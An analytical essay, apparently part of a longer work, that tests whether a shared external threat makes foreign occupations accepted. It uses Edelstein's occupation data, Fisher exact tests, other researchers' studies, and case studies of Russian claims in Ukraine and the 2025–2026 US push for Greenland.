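Edelstein began with the wars since 1815 in the Correlates of War data set, a standard list in political science, and looked for occupations that followed them. He then searched for occupations that had not followed a war. To separate occupations from colonies, he asked whether the occupier planned at the start to hand the territory back. Some of these decisions were close. He includes American rule in the Philippines, which some would call colonial, but leaves out French rule in Syria and Lebanon after the First World War because France seems to have meant to stay. He also leaves out armies that held territory only until someone paid a debt, as German troops did in France after the war of 1870–71.

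This gave him 24 occupations to judge. He thought four more (Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq) were too recent to judge. One of the 24, Israel's occupation of the West Bank and Gaza, had not ended, but he counted it as a failure.

His exclusions affect the result. He left out German rule in the Baltic states from 1941 to 1944 because Germany planned to keep the territory. If included, it would be a failed case in which the ruler and most of the population feared the same enemy. Leaving out annexing regimes makes sense in a study of occupation, but it removes some rulers who could point to a common enemy and still lost people's support.

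To judge success, Edelstein compared what each occupier first wanted with what it achieved, and weighed this against the years and troops this took. He admits that the verdicts are subjective, but thinks that changing a few doubtful ones would not alter his conclusions. Austria shows how much judgement they require. It became neutral in 1955, although each bloc had hoped to win it over. Edelstein counts this as a failure for the Soviet Union but a success for the Western powers, partly because Austria became a democracy with an open economy. Similarly, the United States gained bases in both the Philippines and Okinawa through long and demanding occupations. He rates Okinawa a success but the Philippines a failure, citing the war against Filipino insurgents and the rivalry with Japan that American rule encouraged.

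Edelstein's table is at best indirect evidence about what occupied people wanted, because none of its verdicts measures acceptance. It counts Okinawa as a success although by 1951 most Okinawan voters had signed a petition to return to Japan, and it counts western Austria as a success although Austrians wanted all four powers to leave.

### The results

| Threat to the occupied territory | Success | Mixed | Failure | Total |
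|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared external threat | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Internal threat | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| All occupations | 7 | 4 | 13 | 24 |

The seven occupations with a shared external threat are those of Italy, the western zones of Austria, West Germany, Japan, Okinawa with the islands around it, North Korea and South Korea. Only the occupation of South Korea fell short of full success. Of the other 17 occupations, the only success was the allied occupation of France after the Napoleonic Wars.

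Edelstein did not test whether chance could explain this pattern, because the numbers are too small for the usual chi-squared test. Fisher's exact test works with small numbers. The calculations below, which are not Edelstein's, apply it to his codings and do not count mixed results as successes.

If a shared threat made no difference, the seven successes would fall at random among the 24 occupations. There are 346,104 ways to choose seven occupations out of 24. In 119 of them (7 × 17), the successes include six of the seven threat cases and one other occupation, and in one, they are all seven threat cases. The chance of a pattern at least as strong as Edelstein's is therefore 120/346,104, or roughly 1 in 2,900, so luck alone is a poor explanation.

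### Eight occupations from one war

However, all seven threat cases began between 1943 and 1945. The only other occupation on the list that began in those years, the Soviet one in eastern Austria, had no shared threat and failed. Six of these eight occupations succeeded. If we picked one of the eight at random to be the case without a threat, the chance of picking one of the two that did not succeed would be 2 in 8, or 0.25, so a result like this could easily be luck.

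None of the other 16 occupations had a shared threat, so they can't show what one does. Only one of them succeeded, so success was rare in other periods, but anything else that was unusual about the 1940s could explain the difference. Germany and Japan had surrendered completely, and the United States was far richer than any other country. It was also better prepared than before. Edelstein notes that it had trained officers for the task at universities such as Yale and Virginia, where they studied the languages and history of Germany and Japan.

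The eight cases also violate the test's assumption of independence, because one war produced them all. The United States was an occupier in six of the seven threat cases, and in most of them it feared the same third power. When officials in Washington decided in the late 1940s that the Soviet Union was the main danger, they changed policy in Germany and Japan at about the same time. Austria and Korea each appear twice, once for each side of a divided country. Eight occupations linked in this way provide much less information than eight from different centuries would.

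The results also depend on how Edelstein coded a few doubtful cases. He codes South Korea as facing a shared threat because many of its political leaders feared communism, though he reports that the public was more sceptical. If a shared threat has to frighten most of the population, South Korea should not count. In his 2008 book, also called *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein no longer codes North Korea as facing an external threat. Okinawa is doubtful too, because during the Korean War many islanders wanted American rule to end. The table shows the chance of a pattern at least this strong if threats made no difference, after removing these cases from the threat group one at a time.

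| Cases with a shared external threat | All 24 occupations | The eight begun in 1943–1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as coded in 2004 | 0.0003 | 0.25 |
| Six, without South Korea | 0.00005 | 0.04 |
| Five, without either Korea | 0.0005 | 0.11 |
| Four, without Korea or Okinawa | 0.003 | 0.21 |

The pattern across all 24 occupations holds under every change. Among the eight from the 1940s, recoding only South Korea makes the evidence look fairly good, but recoding North Korea as well weakens it again. These eight cases can't settle the question, because the result depends too much on one scholar's judgement about one country.

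### Similar cases with different outcomes

Another way to test the argument is to compare occupations that were alike in most other respects, such as those of France after 1815 and the German Rhineland after 1918. Both places belonged to a great power that had just lost a long war, and several victors occupied each with about 150,000 troops. Edelstein codes the two the same on all three of his conditions. Both populations needed help, neither faced a shared external threat, and both had good reason to believe the occupiers would leave. Yet he rates France a success and the Rhineland a failure, so something outside his three conditions must explain the difference.

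Agreement among the occupiers is one possible explanation. In the Rhineland, France briefly supported independence for the region, Britain worried about French ambitions, and the Americans mainly wanted to go home. In France, the four main occupying powers worked together. Edelstein points out that they wanted little more than to restore the monarchy, and did so before anyone lost patience.

The allies also had financial leverage over the French government. *To Dictate the Peace* (Marcum 2015) describes how France faced a huge deficit in 1816, largely because it had to pay both an indemnity and the costs of the occupying army. The chief minister, the Duke of Richelieu, asked the allies to reduce the army. They refused while an uncooperative parliament remained in office, and he dissolved it that July. The French government cooperated to save money, not because it shared an enemy with the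 allies.

Korea is an even closer comparison, since both occupations began in 1945 in a country that Japan had ruled as a single colony. In 2004 Edelstein classified both halves as having a shared external threat and said that neither needed help rebuilding. He rated the Soviet occupation of the north a success and the American occupation of the south a mixed result. If both had the same threat, it can't explain why the results differed. The credibility of the occupier's promise to leave, Edelstein's other condition, might explain it, since he rated the Soviet promise as somewhat more believable than the American one.

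His book instead attributes the Soviet Union's success in the north mainly to coercion, despite an unfavourable start. In Marcum's example, Cho Mansik, the most popular politician in Pyongyang, refused in January 1946 to endorse the plan for an international trusteeship, and he and many of his supporters were soon arrested. The Soviet authorities then promoted Kim Il-sung, who had also wanted immediate independence but accepted trusteeship in return for the highest office. Kim's ambition and Cho's arrest explain this outcome better than fear of the United States does.

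Austria fits the argument better. The same people lived under both Western and Soviet occupation, and only the Western powers could offer protection from the Soviet Union. But the Western powers also differed in other ways, such as making a more believable promise to leave. And the Soviet Union was what Austrians feared most, so it could hardly have shared that fear with them.

### Devastation, promises and coercion

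Edelstein's two other conditions, a population that needs help after a war and a believable promise to leave, are also the main alternatives to a shared external threat as explanations for success. The next table counts the occupations he rated as full successes at each level of these conditions, with and without such a threat.

| | Shared external threat | No shared external threat |
|---|---|---|
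| Population needed help | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Need for help was mixed | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Population did not need help | 1 of 2 | 0 of 11 |
| Promise to leave was highly credible | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Promise had medium credibility | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Promise had low credibility | 0 of 1 | 0 of 11 |

The threat cases did better in almost every row, which supports Edelstein's argument. But each row has very few cases, and all the successes in the left column come from the 1940s occupations discussed above. The last row is also a reason not to give the threat all the credit. None of the 12 occupations with a low-credibility promise fully succeeded, and only one of them, South Korea, had a shared threat.

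An occupier can easily promise to leave, but the promise is hard to believe. By one count that Edelstein cites, Britain declared nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907 that it intended to leave Egypt, but it did not fully leave until 1954. Fixed deadlines can also backfire. The 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia gave the international force only a year, which encouraged the former enemies to prepare for more fighting. Edelstein thinks it works better to return power in stages as the population cooperates. In Italy, the Allies handed southern territory back to Italian officials as the front moved north, so people still under military government could see what to expect.

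A shared threat may make such promises more believable. An occupier that wants an ally against a third power has a reason to give the country a working government and an army of its own, as the United States did in West Germany. People might then accept the occupation not only because they want protection but also because the threat is likely to shorten it. Edelstein's codings can't separate these two effects.

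The argument about devastation has a similar problem, because the same bombed city may count as evidence for both explanations. Writing in the US Army journal *Parameters*, Goldstein argues that the United States failed to transform Afghanistan mainly because its limited campaign against terrorists left Afghan society able to fight back, while Germany and Japan were in no position to resist. But devastation can also increase fear. In his book, Edelstein suggests that a ruined country is more exposed to aggressive neighbours and so has more need of a protector.

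Fear of the occupier is a third possibility. In *Planning the Peace and Enforcing the Surrender*, Willard-Foster (2009) studies American efforts to deter resistance in Germany and Japan. She points out that many people who treat the two occupations as models, largely because of their peaceful outcomes, overlook how prominent the threat of violence was early on. In the Belfer Center's *Q&A with Melissa Willard-Foster*, she says that American orders allowed troops to take hostages and level towns that resisted. The Americans also planned to intimidate the population from the air, and they drew some of their lessons on reprisals from Nazi methods against guerrillas. They largely reversed these policies once resistance looked unlikely.

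The orders do not prove that fear kept people quiet, because few Germans can have known what the orders permitted and there was little resistance to punish. But Germans and Japanese had just seen what American bombers could do, which gave them reason to fear the occupiers whether or not they knew of the orders. Some of the calm of 1945 that looks like acceptance may have been acquiescence out of fear.

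Willard-Foster still thinks the Soviet threat was important, but for a different reason. In her view, it gave Washington a strategic interest in investing seriously in rebuilding Germany and Japan just as American fear of guerrilla resistance was fading. She thinks the two occupations would quite likely have gone very differently without that threat. Her argument supports the occupier's half of Edelstein's bargain. It does not require the population to have feared the Soviet Union, since people may simply have welcomed the money and food that the United States sent because of its own fear.

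### Whether success creates the fear

Edelstein also warns that cause and effect can run the other way. When an occupation succeeds, people are more likely to see it as necessary, trust the occupier's promises and come to share its view of the threat. An occupier that lasts long enough can help local politicians who agree with it, and it often has some control over newspapers and schools. The shared fear that a historian finds in a successful occupation may therefore be partly a result of the occupation.

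Timing can help to separate the two. In West Berlin, surveys from 1946 already showed fear of the Soviet Union, well before anyone could call the occupation a success. In Japan, cooperation came years before the Americans presented themselves as protectors. Edelstein thinks that only the Korean War, which began after the occupation of South Korea had ended, cemented that country's alliance with the United States.

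If a shared threat helps, an occupier might want to create one. In 2004 Edelstein doubted that this was possible. He argued that success depends largely on conditions occupiers cannot easily manipulate, and advised great powers to choose carefully where they occupy or, better still, to avoid occupation. He did think occupiers could influence how believable their promises were.

He allows more room for manipulation in the book. There he distinguishes the threat people see when an occupation begins from the threat they see later, and says the occupier's strategies can reinforce or change their perceptions. He says people judge a threat by comparing the occupier with other powers, looking at what each could do, what it seems to want, and whether it has usually given other countries back. An occupier can affect several of these judgements by its own behaviour, without saying anything about the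 third power. However, his clearest example of an occupier overcoming a bad start is the Soviet Union in North Korea, and he credits that success to coercion, not to a change in what Koreans feared.

### The book's new codings and four forecasts

The 2008 book expands the list to 26 completed occupations, and Edelstein still finds only seven successes. He now finds a shared external threat in five cases, all of which succeeded. The other two successes, France after 1815 and North Korea, had no shared external threat. Of the 15 occupations with no external threat and no major internal threat, ten failed. Of the six with a major internal threat, four failed and two had mixed results.

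The earlier test gives almost the same answer here. There are 65,780 ways to choose five occupations out of 26, and in 21 of them all five come from the seven successes, a chance of about 0.0003. But the new list does not solve the old problem, because the five threat cases still appear to be occupations from the 1940s.

The four occupations that Edelstein left unjudged in 2004 offer a fairer test, because he coded them before he could know how they would end.

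| Occupation | Threat, as coded in 2004 | Credibility of the promise to leave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | External and internal | High | No return to war, but foreign troops stayed for decades |
| Kosovo | External and internal | High | Independence in 2008, with foreign troops still present |
| Afghanistan | Internal | Medium | The Taliban retook power in 2021 |
| Iraq | External and internal | Low | Civil war, then American withdrawal in 2011 |

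Edelstein expected occupations with both kinds of threat to be more likely to fail, and named Bosnia and Iraq as examples. He was right to be pessimistic about Iraq, and Afghanistan also ended badly, as his argument about internal threats would suggest. Bosnia and Kosovo have done better than he expected, at least in avoiding another war, although the length of the foreign presence might still make them failures by his standard of cost. In these four cases, the outcomes correspond more closely to how believable the promise to leave was than to the threat, but four cases are too few to show a general rule.

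### Two dissertations from Maryland

Two doctoral dissertations at the University of Maryland tested related claims and reached different conclusions. Mathewson (2013), in *An Occupation with Democratization*, asks when a democracy imposed by an occupier will last. He compares Germany after each world war with Japan and South Korea. He finds that democracy was more likely to take hold when there was an external threat, when the occupier credibly protected the new government against it, and when the occupier provided other benefits.

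Mathewson considers many rival explanations, including re-education, the design of the new institutions and economic growth. But all four of his cases were already on Edelstein's list, and three come from the 1940s. His study therefore looks more closely at the evidence that first suggested the argument, and is not an independent test of it. It also examines whether democracy survived, not whether people had wanted the occupier to stay.

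Marcum's much larger study covers 137 military occupations that resulted from wars between states from 1815 to 2003. They include wartime regimes that Edelstein left out, such as several German ones in Europe. Marcum counts an occupation as a success if the occupier had a commitment to its main goals by the time it left, and as a failure if it achieved only some of its goals. He ignores what happened later because he thinks it unfair to judge leaders by events they could not foresee.

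Marcum then used 134 of the cases to estimate how different conditions changed the chance of success. In all four versions of his model, an international threat made success slightly less likely, but the effect was never statistically significant. The estimate in the first version is −0.43 with a standard error of 0.40, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly −1.2 to 0.4. That range includes a substantial harmful effect, no effect and a modest helpful one.

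This is weak evidence against Edelstein for two reasons. First, Edelstein's argument requires both the occupier and the occupied population to fear a rival power, but Marcum measures only whether the occupier saw the rival as a danger to its interests in the territory. He found it too hard to establish what past populations feared. He therefore counts Japan as a threat to the American occupation of the Philippines whether or not Filipinos were afraid of it. Marcum replies, with some justification, that Edelstein never defined exactly what counts as a threat.

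The second problem is that Marcum's model also controls for whether an insurgency broke out. In Edelstein's argument, a shared threat helps an occupation mainly by reducing the population's resistance. Controlling for insurgency therefore leaves much of that benefit out of the estimate of the threat's effect.

The other results are more informative about what makes occupations fail. The chance of success falls from 45 to 17 per cent when there is an insurgency, and from 50 to 33 per cent when the occupier uses force against civilians. Some occupiers may have turned to force because they were already losing, which would explain part of the second drop. Longer occupations were also slightly less likely to succeed, though Edelstein believes that success takes time. Both could be true if failing occupiers put off leaving.

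Marcum mainly studies how occupiers deal with local leaders. He finds that occupiers do best when they leave those leaders some power but reward or punish them according to what they do. This raises the chance of success to 61 per cent, from 28 per cent when occupiers make the leaders' decisions for them. He had to infer each occupier's strategy from histories written after the outcome was known, so the true effect may be smaller. But the finding suggests that an occupier can often get what it wants from a few officials, whatever the rest of the population thinks.

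He also says that a third power might make an occupation harder, because local leaders who hope it will rescue them have less reason to give in. After Chile captured Lima in 1881, it needed a Peruvian government that would cede territory. The new president, Francisco García Calderón, refused, apparently because he expected American support. The Chileans dissolved his government and later arrested him. A third power may be a friend to some of the occupied people and an enemy to others, and a count of rival powers does not capture that difference.

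### New data on resistance

Later researchers have counted many more occupations than Edelstein. *Concluding Conquest*, a project on why occupations end, counts 42 that began after the Second World War, of which 13 were ongoing. Edelstein's 2004 list has 14 that began in 1945 or later, including the four he did not judge. Simon Collard-Wexler, in a Columbia University dissertation on violent resistance, finds more than 160 military occupations since 1900. These totals differ mainly because the researchers define occupation differently. A broader definition provides more cases to compare, but some involve rulers who never meant to leave.

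Resistance is a better measure of public opinion than the occupier's success, but people who don't resist may have acquiesced to foreign rule without accepting it. *Understanding Resilience in Anti-Occupation Resistance Movements*, a project at the terrorism research consortium START, addresses part of this problem by expanding an existing data set of violent and nonviolent campaigns to study how movements keep going under repression. If repression can stop some movements and not others, an occupation that meets little resistance may have suppressed its opponents without winning anyone over.

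It is also hard to tell whether an occupier's policy causes resistance or responds to it. Plausibly Exogenous (2025), in *Political Devolution*, describes how Ferwerda and Miller tried to solve this problem in a 2014 study of wartime France. They compared towns on either side of the line between the German-run zone and Vichy territory, assuming that the side a town near the line fell on was largely arbitrary. They concluded that rule by French officials reduced resistance. Monteiro and Kocher's finding about railways near the line challenges this conclusion, because saboteurs had more targets worth attacking on the German side. Even if Ferwerda and Miller are right, their result concerns who governed, since people on both sides faced the same foreign powers.

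### Surveys of people living with foreign troops

Surveys can measure acceptance directly. One of the most relevant is from Afghanistan, where Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) studied 2,754 people in 204 villages for *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*. Because asking villagers openly whether they supported the Taliban or the NATO-led force could have put them in danger, the researchers asked what they thought of various reforms, and told some of them that one of the two sides backed the reform. The difference between their answers and those of villagers who weren't told showed how people felt about that side.

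Villagers harmed by the NATO-led force supported it less and the Taliban more, but those harmed by the Taliban did not support the foreign force more. The villages were in Pashtun areas where the Taliban was strong, so people elsewhere may have reacted differently. The Taliban was also an internal threat in Edelstein's terms, and he would not expect it to unite people behind an occupier. Still, the result shows that people can be harmed by an occupier's enemy without coming to value the occupier. Some may have blamed the foreigners for failing to protect them or for bringing the war to their village.

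Allen, Flynn, Machain and Stravers (2020), in *Outside the Wire*, surveyed people in 14 countries that host American troops by agreement. Those who had met American military personnel, or who gained economically from their presence, had more favourable views of the troops and of the American people and government. People in the same country face the same foreign enemies, so differences between them must have other sources, such as daily contact or a job at the base. Part of the effect may arise because people who already liked Americans were more willing to meet them or work for them.

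These results fit the earlier evidence that treatment matters as well as fear. In the decision rule, a job at the base lowers the harm a person expects from the foreigners (h), so a smaller threat is enough to make their presence worthwhile. But hosting an ally's troops differs from living under its rule, because a German or Japanese voter who dislikes American bases can support a party that wants them closed, while people under occupation usually have no such choice.

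## Claims of protection in Ukraine and Greenland, 2014–2026

Since 2014 two great powers have said that they must control another country's territory to protect it. Russia seized Crimea and later other parts of Ukraine, claiming that Ukrainian nationalists and NATO endangered the people there. From 2025 President Donald Trump argued that the United States needed Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, because of Russia and China. The United States has not occupied Greenland. At first, people in both places could check these claims against other sources.

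### Russia's case for taking Crimea

In February 2014, after months of protests in Kyiv, President Viktor Yanukovych fled and his opponents took power. Within days, Russian soldiers without insignia seized key buildings in Crimea, where 58 per cent of people had called themselves ethnic Russians in the 2001 census. Russia annexed it on 18 March, so Russian control of Crimea was not an occupation in Edelstein's sense. President Vladimir Putin said that neo-Nazis and other extremists had carried out a coup in Kyiv, and that NATO's navy might have ended up in Sevastopol, the home port of Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

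Both claims had some basis but were exaggerated. Far-right groups had fought in the front line of the protests, and the new parliament voted to repeal a law that protected the use of Russian, though the acting president never signed the repeal. But in the presidential election that May, the two main far-right candidates together won about 2 per cent of the vote. NATO had promised in 2008 that Ukraine would join one day, but Ukraine had been officially non-aligned since 2010, and fewer than one in five Ukrainians wanted to join. By October 2022 more than four in five did, largely because of what Russia had done since.

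United Nations human rights monitors looked into the reported attacks on ethnic Russians and concluded in April 2014 that some had occurred, but that they were neither systematic nor widespread. They also thought that greatly exaggerated stories of harassment had created a climate of fear, which added to support for joining Russia.

### Existing sympathy and persuasion in Crimea

Estimates of how many Crimeans already wanted to join Russia depend on how pollsters asked. KIIS, a Ukrainian institute, finished its survey a few days before Yanukovych fled. It interviewed about 2,000 people across Ukraine, so only about a hundred of them must have lived in Crimea.

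| Survey of Crimea | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations Development Programme, 2009–2011 | Would support joining Russia | About two-thirds |
| International Republican Institute, May 2013 | Chose joining Russia from a list of options | 23% |
| KIIS, February 2014 | Ukraine and Russia should unite in one state | 41% |
| Gallup, April 2014 | The referendum result reflected most people's views | 83% |
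| Levada, December 2014 | Support joining Russia | 86% |
| Levada, December 2019 | Support joining Russia | 82% |

The official result of the referendum on 16 March 2014, 97 per cent for Russia, is weak evidence of what Crimeans wanted, because Russian soldiers controlled the peninsula and the ballot had no option for keeping things as they were. The later surveys are better evidence, and they leave little doubt that a majority accepted the annexation. Some had wanted it for years, and others may have come to accept it because they feared the new government in Kyiv. Money also mattered. Russian pensions were higher, and about three-quarters of the people Gallup interviewed expected joining Russia to improve their lives.

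Fear may also have made people say yes. From May 2014, anyone in Crimea who publicly called for its return to Ukraine risked prison, so a cautious person would not tell a survey interviewer that they wanted this. Many opponents of Russian rule had also left and Russians had moved in, so the 2014 and 2019 surveys sampled slightly different populations.

Crimean Tatars, about 12 per cent of Crimea's population, feared Russia, the would-be protector. Stalin had deported them all in 1944, and most of their leaders called for a boycott of the referendum. In the Levada surveys, commissioned by Western political geographers and political scientists, the share of Tatars who approved of joining Russia rose from 39 per cent in 2014 to 58 per cent in 2019. Between those surveys, Russia banned their representative body, the Mejlis, and jailed activists, so it is hard to know how much of the rise came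 from people hiding their views.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from north-eastern Ukraine, which Russia did not then control. The political scientists Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas compared places that could receive Russian television with similar places nearby that could not. Russian television increased the vote for pro-Russian parties in 2014, but mainly among people who already leaned towards Russia. It had little effect on people with strongly pro-Ukrainian views, and may have turned some of them further against those parties. If Crimeans responded similarly, the reports about extremists led many people who already sympathised with Russia to support annexation, but persuaded few opponents.

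### A real war in the Donbas

In the Donbas, the industrial region of eastern Ukraine, fewer people wanted to join Russia. In April 2014 KIIS found that 28 per cent of people in Donetsk province and 30 per cent in Luhansk were in favour, while just over half in each were against. That month Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, led armed men across the border and seized the town of Sloviansk. He later said that he had pulled the trigger of the war, and that without his unit the unrest would have fizzled out.

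Russian television also reported invented atrocities. In July 2014 Channel One broadcast a woman's story that Ukrainian soldiers had crucified a small boy on Lenin Square in Sloviansk. The town has no square of that name, and reporters who went there found nobody who had heard of the killing. But people in the separatist areas had a real reason to fear the Ukrainian army, because it was shelling them. Girkin's men and their successors had partly provoked the shelling by bringing the fighting to these towns and firing from among the houses.

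Many people in the separatist areas still did not want Russian rule. The Berlin research centre ZOiS surveyed the areas by telephone in 2016 and 2019, interviewing about 1,200 people each time. In both years, more than half wanted the area to belong to Ukraine, usually with special status, and about 45 per cent wanted it to belong to Russia. In a January 2022 survey by a different pollster, slightly more than half chose Russia. The difference may be due to method as much as to opinion. People under an armed authority have reason to be wary of unknown callers, and more than a million had fled the region, many to other parts of Ukraine.

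### Staged incidents and the invasion of 2022

When Putin launched the full invasion on 24 February 2022, he said it was to protect people in the Donbas who had faced eight years of genocide. By the end of 2021, United Nations monitors had counted at least 3,400 civilian deaths in the conflict, including both sides of the front line. Most of these deaths were in the first two years, and 25 were in 2021. The International Court of Justice said in March 2022 that it had seen no evidence to support the claim of genocide.

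Separatist and Russian media had used fabricated incidents to create a pretext. On 18 February, separatist leaders announced an emergency evacuation, claiming that a Ukrainian attack was imminent, but the videos' metadata showed that they had recorded the announcements two days earlier. A few days later, separatists displayed burnt bodies from what they called a Ukrainian roadside bomb. Experts consulted by the investigative group Bellingcat found that one skull had been cut open, as in an autopsy, before the supposed explosion. Somebody had apparently supplied corpses to make the story believable, as at Gleiwitz in 1939.

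On the day of the announcements, open-source investigators pointed out the dates in the video files. Bellingcat did not publish the experts' findings about the bodies until 28 February, four days after the invasion began. People in Donetsk who watched only local and Russian television were unlikely to hear of either.

### Television, schools and the internet under Russian rule

Russia soon restricted Crimeans' access to claims that competed with its own. The new authorities in Crimea took Ukrainian channels off the air in March 2014, and in April 2015 they forced out ATR, the main Crimean Tatar channel, by refusing it a licence. The number of pupils in Crimea learning in Ukrainian fell from 12,694 in the school year before annexation to 371 three years later. Some parents probably chose Russian because universities and employers now required it, but United Nations monitors also reported pressure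 from school administrators.

The regions taken in 2022 went through the same changes in months. Russian troops seized the television tower in Kherson within days of entering the city. By June they had routed the city's internet traffic through a Crimean company, which let them block Ukrainian sites. In September schools switched to the Russian curriculum. Officials threatened parents with fines or loss of custody if they kept their children at home, though some children secretly continued with Ukrainian lessons online.

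This control makes later opinion hard to interpret. If people in these regions come to believe that Nazis run Ukraine, it may be because they find the claim convincing or because they have heard no other for years. Anyone who doubts it also has good reason to say nothing, since soldiers searched phones at checkpoints for signs of pro-Ukrainian views and detained and tortured people they suspected.

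### Kherson and Zaporizhzhia

In the KIIS survey of April 2014, fewer than one in ten people in the southern provinces of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia wanted to join Russia. When Russian troops arrived in March 2022, crowds with Ukrainian flags gathered in Kherson, Melitopol and other towns, and some people stood in front of military vehicles. Most of these towns were largely Russian-speaking, so speaking Russian evidently did not make people want Russia's protection. Soldiers broke up the protests with gunfire and stun grenades, and by late spring the demonstrations had mostly stopped. But people kept resisting by hanging yellow ribbons at night and passing on the positions of Russian troops, and partisans killed several officials who worked for the occupiers.

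In late September 2022 Russia held referendums in four Ukrainian provinces it partly controlled. Armed men accompanied some of the officials who collected votes from door to door. The official result in Kherson was 87 per cent for joining Russia. On 11 November Ukrainian troops returned to the city, and residents filled the main square to welcome them. The crowd was not a representative sample either, since most people who had worked with the Russians had left by then. Even so, the welcome makes it hard to believe that 87 per cent of voters had freely chosen Russia seven weeks earlier.

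### The American claim to Greenland

Greenland's 57,000 people have their own government, but Denmark is still responsible for defence and foreign policy. In January 2025 Trump said the island was vital to American security and that Denmark should give it up. A year later he still had not ruled out force. On 14 January 2026 he said there was "not a thing that Denmark can do" if Russia or China wanted to occupy Greenland (DW, 2026).

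Trump also repeatedly said that Russian and Chinese ships surrounded the island. The head of Denmark's Joint Arctic Command replied that his forces could see none (Gronholt-Pedersen and Laizans, *Danish general says there are no Chinese or Russian ships near Greenland*, 2026). The Danish foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, said that no Chinese warship had been there in the past decade. Denmark had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but two senior Nordic diplomats with access to NATO intelligence gave the Financial Times the same account (Reuters, *Nordics Reject Trump’s Claim Of Chinese And Russian Ships Around Greenland*, 2026).

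Trump exaggerated the threat to Greenland, but the concern was real. A fact-check published by EDMO notes that Danish military intelligence expects China to seek a military presence in the Arctic, eventually including missile submarines under the ice, and that China's long-term interests extend to Greenland.

### How Greenlanders saw the danger

Greenlanders gave their views on Russia and China in the spring of 2024, before the dispute began, in 702 telephone interviews reported in Nielsen and Ackrén's *The Second Foreign and Security Policy Opinion Poll in Greenland* (2024). Just under a third of respondents rated the threat to security as high or very high, up from about a quarter in 2021. A different company ran the 2021 survey, which may account for some of the change. When respondents named the main challenges facing Greenland, 24.4 per cent of the answers were about the cost of living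 and only 2.2 per cent about military threats in the Arctic.

Even so, most Greenlanders were wary of the countries Trump would later name. In 2024, 69 per cent wanted less cooperation with Russia and 55 per cent wanted less with China, both up by about ten points, and three-quarters wanted to protect the economy from Chinese investment. But 80 per cent did not want Greenland simply to follow American policy on China. On security, 44 per cent wanted to give priority to closer cooperation with NATO, 19 per cent with the United States and 16 per cent with the EU and other European states.

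Verian's *Opinion poll in Greenland, January 2025* (2025) found that 85 per cent of Greenlanders opposed leaving Denmark to join the United States, with 6 per cent in favour and 9 per cent undecided. Verian interviewed only 497 people, over the internet, but the margin is too wide for any plausible error to reverse. In the same poll, 56 per cent said they would vote for independence, so many of those who rejected American rule did not want Danish rule either.

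In the same poll, 45 per cent of Greenlanders saw Trump's interest as a threat and 43 per cent saw it as an opportunity, according to Radio Canada International's *Greenlanders overwhelmingly oppose becoming part of the United States, poll shows*. Only 6 per cent wanted to join the United States, so most of those who saw an opportunity were presumably thinking of trade, investment or a better bargaining position with Denmark.

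### An alliance that already protected them

The United States could already defend Greenland without governing it. Under a 1951 agreement, it had about 50 bases there at the height of the Cold War, but now has only one, the Pituffik Space Base, according to Fortune (2026). AFP's *US, Denmark to renegotiate 1951 Greenland defence pact* (2026) explains that it could also send more troops if it informed the Danish and Greenlandic authorities first. NATO's promise of mutual defence also covered Greenland.

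A small change to the decision rule shows why this matters. Let qA be the chance of conquest under the existing alliance. A person then prefers the new protector's rule only if:

h < (qA − q1) × H

In the original example, with H at 100 and h at 10, the person accepted foreign rule because it cut the chance of conquest from 0.30 to 0.05. If an existing alliance already lowers the chance to 0.06, the new protector's rule is worth only 1, which is less than h, so the person refuses. The fear of conquest is the same in both cases. Like neutrality in Austria, an alliance gives people a way to be safer without foreign rule.

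The rule also shows that a would-be ruler has to attack people's confidence in their existing protection. If people come to think that qA is 0.20, the new protector's rule is worth 15 and they should accept it. Trump's remarks about Danish weakness were an argument of this kind. A threat to seize an ally's territory could also weaken the alliance itself. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that NATO would stop if the United States attacked another member, DW reported.

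Greenland's other protectors also depended on the United States. In January 2026 several European countries sent small numbers of soldiers to the island, and Frederiksen said that NATO states supported a "permanent presence" around it. But when NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, told Europeans to "keep on dreaming" if they thought they could defend themselves without America, she conceded that doing so would be extremely difficult at present (AFP's *Denmark PM says Europe can improve defences 'now'* (2026)).

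Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, nevertheless took Denmark's side. "We choose NATO, the Kingdom of Denmark and the EU," he said on 13 January (Thorsson, 2026, *‘We choose Denmark,’ Greenland PM says ahead of White House meeting*). Some Danes had come to see the United States, the proposed protector, as the danger. In a poll for the Danish Broadcasting Corporation that February, 60 per cent of Danes called the United States an adversary and 17 per cent called it an ally (Yang and Zhang, 2026, *Poll shows majority of Danes see U.S. as adversary*).

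### The agreement of 2026

Trump dropped the threat of force on 21 January 2026, after meeting Rutte in Davos. The three governments then negotiated for months, and their leaders signed a security agreement in New York in September. CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S* (2026) quotes Trump describing it as "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland".

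The terms are narrower than that. Percival (2026) reports in *Trump secures Greenland military deal* that Greenland remains part of the Kingdom of Denmark and keeps its right to self-determination. The United States may build new facilities at Narsarsuaq in the south and Mestersvig in the north-east, and it gains a say over sensitive foreign investment. The agreement has no expiry date, and all parties must consent to any change. If Greenland becomes independent, it must stay in NATO, so it could not choose neutrality as Austria did.

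Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to ABC News' *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and US* (2026). The party Naleraq complained that Greenland had gained too little for its economy and environment (Petersen, *Forsvarsaftale med USA skal andenbehandles i Inatsisartut i dag*, 2026). The Danish parliament approved the agreement on 19 November by 109 votes to none, after which it needed only a formal note to Washington to take effect (ABC News, *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US*, 2026).

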